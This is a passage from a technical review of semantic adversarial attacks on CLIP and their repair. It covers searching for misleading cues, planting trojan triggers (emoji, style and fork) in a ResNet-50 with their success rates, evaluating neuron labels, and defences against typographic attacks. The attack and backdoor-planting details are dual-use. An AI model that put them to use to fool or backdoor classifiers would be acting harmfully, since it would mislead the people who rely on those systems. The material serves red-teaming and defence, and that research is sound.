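The objection is stronger when the cue resembles the target class. For the task horse → automobile, the words that best describe neuron 2914 include "cabriolet", "motorhome" and "yacht". A cabriolet is a car, so if one stands beside the horse, "automobile" is a correct answer and the picture is invalid. Judges may disagree about whether a motorhome is an automobile, and the contest rule would exclude that picture. If the cue is a yacht, every judge should say "horse". The same neuron can therefore supply both fair and unfair cues. Whoever filtered the pictures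 had to judge borderline objects such as the motorhome.

An image can be unusual without being ambiguous. Clutter alone seldom fooled CLIP in the random-neuron baseline, but classifiers also make mistakes on the photographs in ImageNet-A, which nobody composed to confuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and their graduate-student reviewers memorised the classes so that they could reject any photograph showing more than one. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the photographs correctly, compared with about 2% for a DenseNet-121.

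The same precautions would be easy to apply to the CLIP pictures. The 15 runs with second-order effects produced only about 146 successes in total, so a few independent judges could label them all in an afternoon.

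## Can the images be used to test or repair a model?

Developers can search for scenes that mislead CLIP before attackers do. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that developers could use the images to prepare for attacks, and perhaps fine-tune CLIP on them to prevent the errors. They also propose using the attack's success rate to compare methods of interpreting neurons. They did not test whether fine-tuning prevents the errors, so the evidence on that comes from work on similar faults.

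### Finding faults before deployment

For any two class names, the pipeline produces 25 words for things that may change CLIP's prediction from the first class to the second. Scoring the words takes little computation, so a developer could do it for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, or for ImageNet's 999,000. Checking them takes much longer, because someone has to generate pictures and look at them. About one picture in ten fooled CLIP in the published test, so the words are only suggestions for what to test.

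The scores also don't measure how often a cue appears beside the true object where the system will run, or how much harm the error would do, so a developer has to judge both. A yacht rarely appears beside a horse, and the error would probably be harmless, but a cue that often appears near stop signs is worth testing even if its score is low.

Developers usually look for errors with a test set, which can reveal only errors caused by what it contains. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) use this limit to argue for tools that generate new images.

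Comparing two versions of one picture helps confirm a suspected cue. *DiG-IN* (2023) starts from a photograph and alters it to raise or lower one neuron's activation. For a neuron that earlier researchers had marked as spurious for the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand. Another test uses images that show the cue without the object. If a classifier still predicts the class, it must be relying on the cue. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes Spurious ImageNet, a collection of such images for 100 ImageNet classes.

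### Planted faults

Nobody knows all the faults in a real model, so it is hard to say what share a search misses. Casper and colleagues solved this by planting 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained it for two more epochs on data in which a small fraction of the images had a trigger and a wrong label. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

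| Type of trigger | Example | Success rates of the four faults |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Whole image redrawn in a new style | Elephant skin → ice cream | 82–100% |
| Object that is naturally in the scene | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

The faults in the last row are the most similar to semantic adversarial examples. The researchers had taught the network to report "cicada" when it saw a fork, but this worked on less than a third of test images, possibly because an object in a natural scene is often small and the rest of the scene also affects the output. A low success rate therefore doesn't mean a link is weak or accidental.

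The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's answer. They gave the tools images that contained a pasted trigger and compared the highlighted areas with the trigger's true position. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested seven tools that generate images without access to the triggers, and measured how much the images helped people identify the planted faults. These tools did better, but still left much room for improvement. The method of generated patches that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues introduced in 2021 did best on average. Because the benchmark and this method share an author, an independent replication would be useful.

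The test was also easier than a real search, because planted faults tend to be strong associations and the tools searched for a known target class. The CLIP pipeline, which is newer than this benchmark, also requires knowing the two classes. Someone could test it in the same way by teaching CLIP to confuse forks with cicadas and checking whether "fork" appears among the 25 words. Unlike the pipeline's success rate, this kind of test would show how many faults it misses.

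### Attack success as a measure of interpretability

Gandelsman and colleagues argue that a better understanding of a model's components should lead to better attacks, and that their attack uses few enough resources to make measuring this practical. Their proposal avoids asking people whether a description seems right, a method the BERT study showed to be unreliable.

An attack can fail even when the description of the neurons is correct, because the language model or the image generator may omit the cue. Suppose one method of describing neurons suggests objects that appear clearly in 40% of the pictures, and a quarter of those pictures fool CLIP. A second method suggests cues that fool CLIP half the time when they appear, but they are harder to draw and appear in only 20% of the pictures. Both methods succeed with 10% of the pictures, although the second found stronger cues.

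An attack can also succeed without an understanding of neurons. If the link between yachts and cars comes from the training data, a method that picked "yacht" from captions would work just as well.

The comparison is fairer when every method uses the same generators and classes, as Gandelsman and colleagues' baselines did. It still favours methods that produce words for concrete objects over equally accurate ones that produce words like "governance". A method also gets no credit for correctly finding that a neuron responds to only one thing, because an attacker can't use that finding.

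Small differences between methods would be hard to detect. A researcher needs about 1,800 independent pictures per method to distinguish success rates of 10% and 13% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The CLIP study used 1,500 pictures per method, and they were not fully independent. That is enough to distinguish 9.7% from 2.1%, but not to tell which of two similarly successful methods is better.

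### Checking neuron labels with generated images

A more direct test is to generate pictures of what a label names and check whether the neuron responds. MAIA, a system from 2024, includes such tests in a longer investigation. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, its model, which handles both images and text, receives a question about a neuron and a set of tools, such as one that collects the images that activate the neuron most. The model forms a hypothesis, tests it and repeats the process before answering.

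*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A language model proposes a label, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The label's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. The language model then uses the scores to propose another label, usually for ten rounds. One neuron's early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting".

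Across six image models, a picture generated from LINE's label activated the neuron more than a control picture did 95% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect, an older method that picks labels from a fixed list. About a quarter of LINE's final labels were not in its starting vocabulary. However, LINE used the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, its score fell but still beat those of the older methods.

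They therefore also used real photographs to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well each photograph matched the label, according to a separate image-text model. LINE again did better than CLIP-Dissect, but the average correlations were only 0.047 and 0.024, respectively. Even the better labels explained very little of the variation in activation, at least by this model's measure of a match.

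In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) allow several labels per neuron. They group the image regions that most activate a neuron, label each group and generate pictures from each label. A picture counts as a success if it activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary test images do. In a ResNet-50, 86.3% of the pictures succeeded, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect.

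Part of that lead comes from discarding labels that score below the average and then recalculating the average. If three labels score 20%, 60% and 100%, the average is 60%, but dropping the first raises it to 80%. Without this step, the method's rate was 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect's. Discarding bad labels is still useful to a developer, who would rather have no label than a wrong one.

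These tests have a weakness that matters especially for polysemantic neurons. For example, a set of 1,000 photographs might include 10 ships, 10 cars and 20 other vehicles, and a neuron might respond to every ship and car and nothing else.

| Label | Pictures of the label that activate the neuron | Activating pictures that fit the label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Ship or car | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
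| Vehicle | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |

A test with generated pictures measures only the first column, where "ship" gets a perfect score even though it leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 ways of scoring labels for this problem. They took correct labels, made them too narrow by randomly removing half of the matching images or too broad by adding as many wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures, including IoU and correlation, passed both tests. Both scores in the benchmark on which LINE did so well failed, so Zaigrajew and colleagues added the correlation check.

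Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests based on generated images favour labels that are too specific and shouldn't be the only evidence. This hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one correct cue, but a developer who wants to know whether a neuron has other meanings needs a test that can detect missing meanings. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may follow only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, so it could find the ships without ever testing a car.

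### Retraining a classifier to ignore a cue

Once a developer has confirmed a spurious cue, one remedy is to make the classifier rely on it less. Dreyer and colleagues did this for their melanoma classifier, which treated red backgrounds as evidence against melanoma. They estimated the direction of "red hue" in the image vectors, then trained a new linear classifier on vectors with random amounts of this direction added. For a linear model with weights $w$ trained on squared error, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ along a direction $u$ of length 1 adds, on average,

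$$\sigma^2\,(w^\top u)^2$$

to the training error. Training therefore favours weights that ignore $u$. With the new classifier, making the pictures redder cut accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before.

The repair did not alter the image encoder, so it still represents red backgrounds. In the new classifier, the main red-hue component counted as evidence for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid only if the component responds to redness in the lesion itself.

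Other researchers have made similar repairs by acting on the spurious components directly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes SpuFix, which takes directions that people have marked as spurious in one ResNet-50, then finds and removes the matching components in another classifier. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports that automatic descriptions of neurons helped reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading text in images.

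Zero-shot CLIP has no trained classifier to adjust, because its class directions come from the text encoder. To repair it, a developer has to change the image vectors, the class texts or the model itself.

### Suppressing the response to written words

The best evidence on repairing CLIP concerns typographic attacks, such as the word "iPod" written over a meerkat. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used an SAE on CLIP's last layer to find features that encode writing, by comparing photographs with copies that had misleading words added. The table shows accuracy on three collections of typographic attacks after suppressing those features, along with results for Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that learns a prefix for the text encoder.

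| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features suppressed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Both defences helped greatly on the third collection but only modestly on the first two.

Other defences act on attention heads. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced information about written words through CLIP and found that it appears abruptly in the second half of the layers, where attention heads add it to the class token. The defence removes only those heads' contributions to the class token.

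In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the text-reading heads without labelled images by training a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, that keeps the heads separate. Text-reading heads tend to have features whose top images look quite different but contain similar writing. Shifting these heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than about 1%. A second version almost eliminated this loss by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong.

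Written words are an unusually easy case, because CLIP processes them mostly in a few heads, and an object classifier can work without those heads. By contrast, the neurons that semantic adversarial examples exploit also help CLIP to recognise real objects. In the invented cat and elephant example, removing the shared neuron's effect restores the label "cat". But if a picture of a dog is at (2.5, 3) and the neuron contributes 2 to the second number, removing the neuron's effect moves the picture to (2.5, 1), and CLIP labels the dog a cat.

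### What sparse autoencoders leave in place

Suppressing an SAE feature can be more precise than removing a neuron. If the SAE has separated "elephant" from "dog", a developer can remove the first and keep the second. The SAE writes a vector $x$ inside CLIP as

$$x=\sum_i a_i v_i+b+\epsilon,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

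An SAE's output is only a new description of the same vector, so it makes the cause of the error easier to see but doesn't correct it. Training an SAE doesn't change CLIP's weights, and CLIP still compares the whole vector with each class text. In the invented example, the directions of "elephant" and "dog" have an overlap of 0.28. An SAE might correctly assign "elephant" a strength of 2 and "dog" a strength of 0, but the elephant would still add 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 to the dot product with "dog".

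To correct it, the developer has to alter $x$ while CLIP is running. Removing the elephant feature for every image would make CLIP worse at recognising elephants. The repair may also be incomplete, because some of the misleading signal can remain in $\epsilon$ or in other features. Dreyer and colleagues' SAE has 30,000 directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so its directions overlap too.

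### Fine-tuning on the pictures

Fine-tuning would change CLIP's weights, so it could reduce the overlap itself. The pictures are suitable for fine-tuning because whoever filters them has already confirmed their true class. Pictures that don't fool CLIP could also serve as training data.

But CLIP might learn less than the developer intends. It could learn to recognise the image generator's style. It could also learn that a yacht beside a horse does not indicate a car, but still make the error when the yacht is beside a dog. CLIP would also still have to fit the same concepts into the same number of dimensions, so reducing one overlap could increase another.

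A convincing test would therefore include class pairs not used in fine-tuning, pictures from a different generator, and ordinary photographs to check that general accuracy has not fallen. The developer would also have to recalculate the neurons' directions and word lists and attack the repaired model from scratch. The new attack is particularly important because attackers can adapt to a repaired classifier, as the work on adaptive generators showed.
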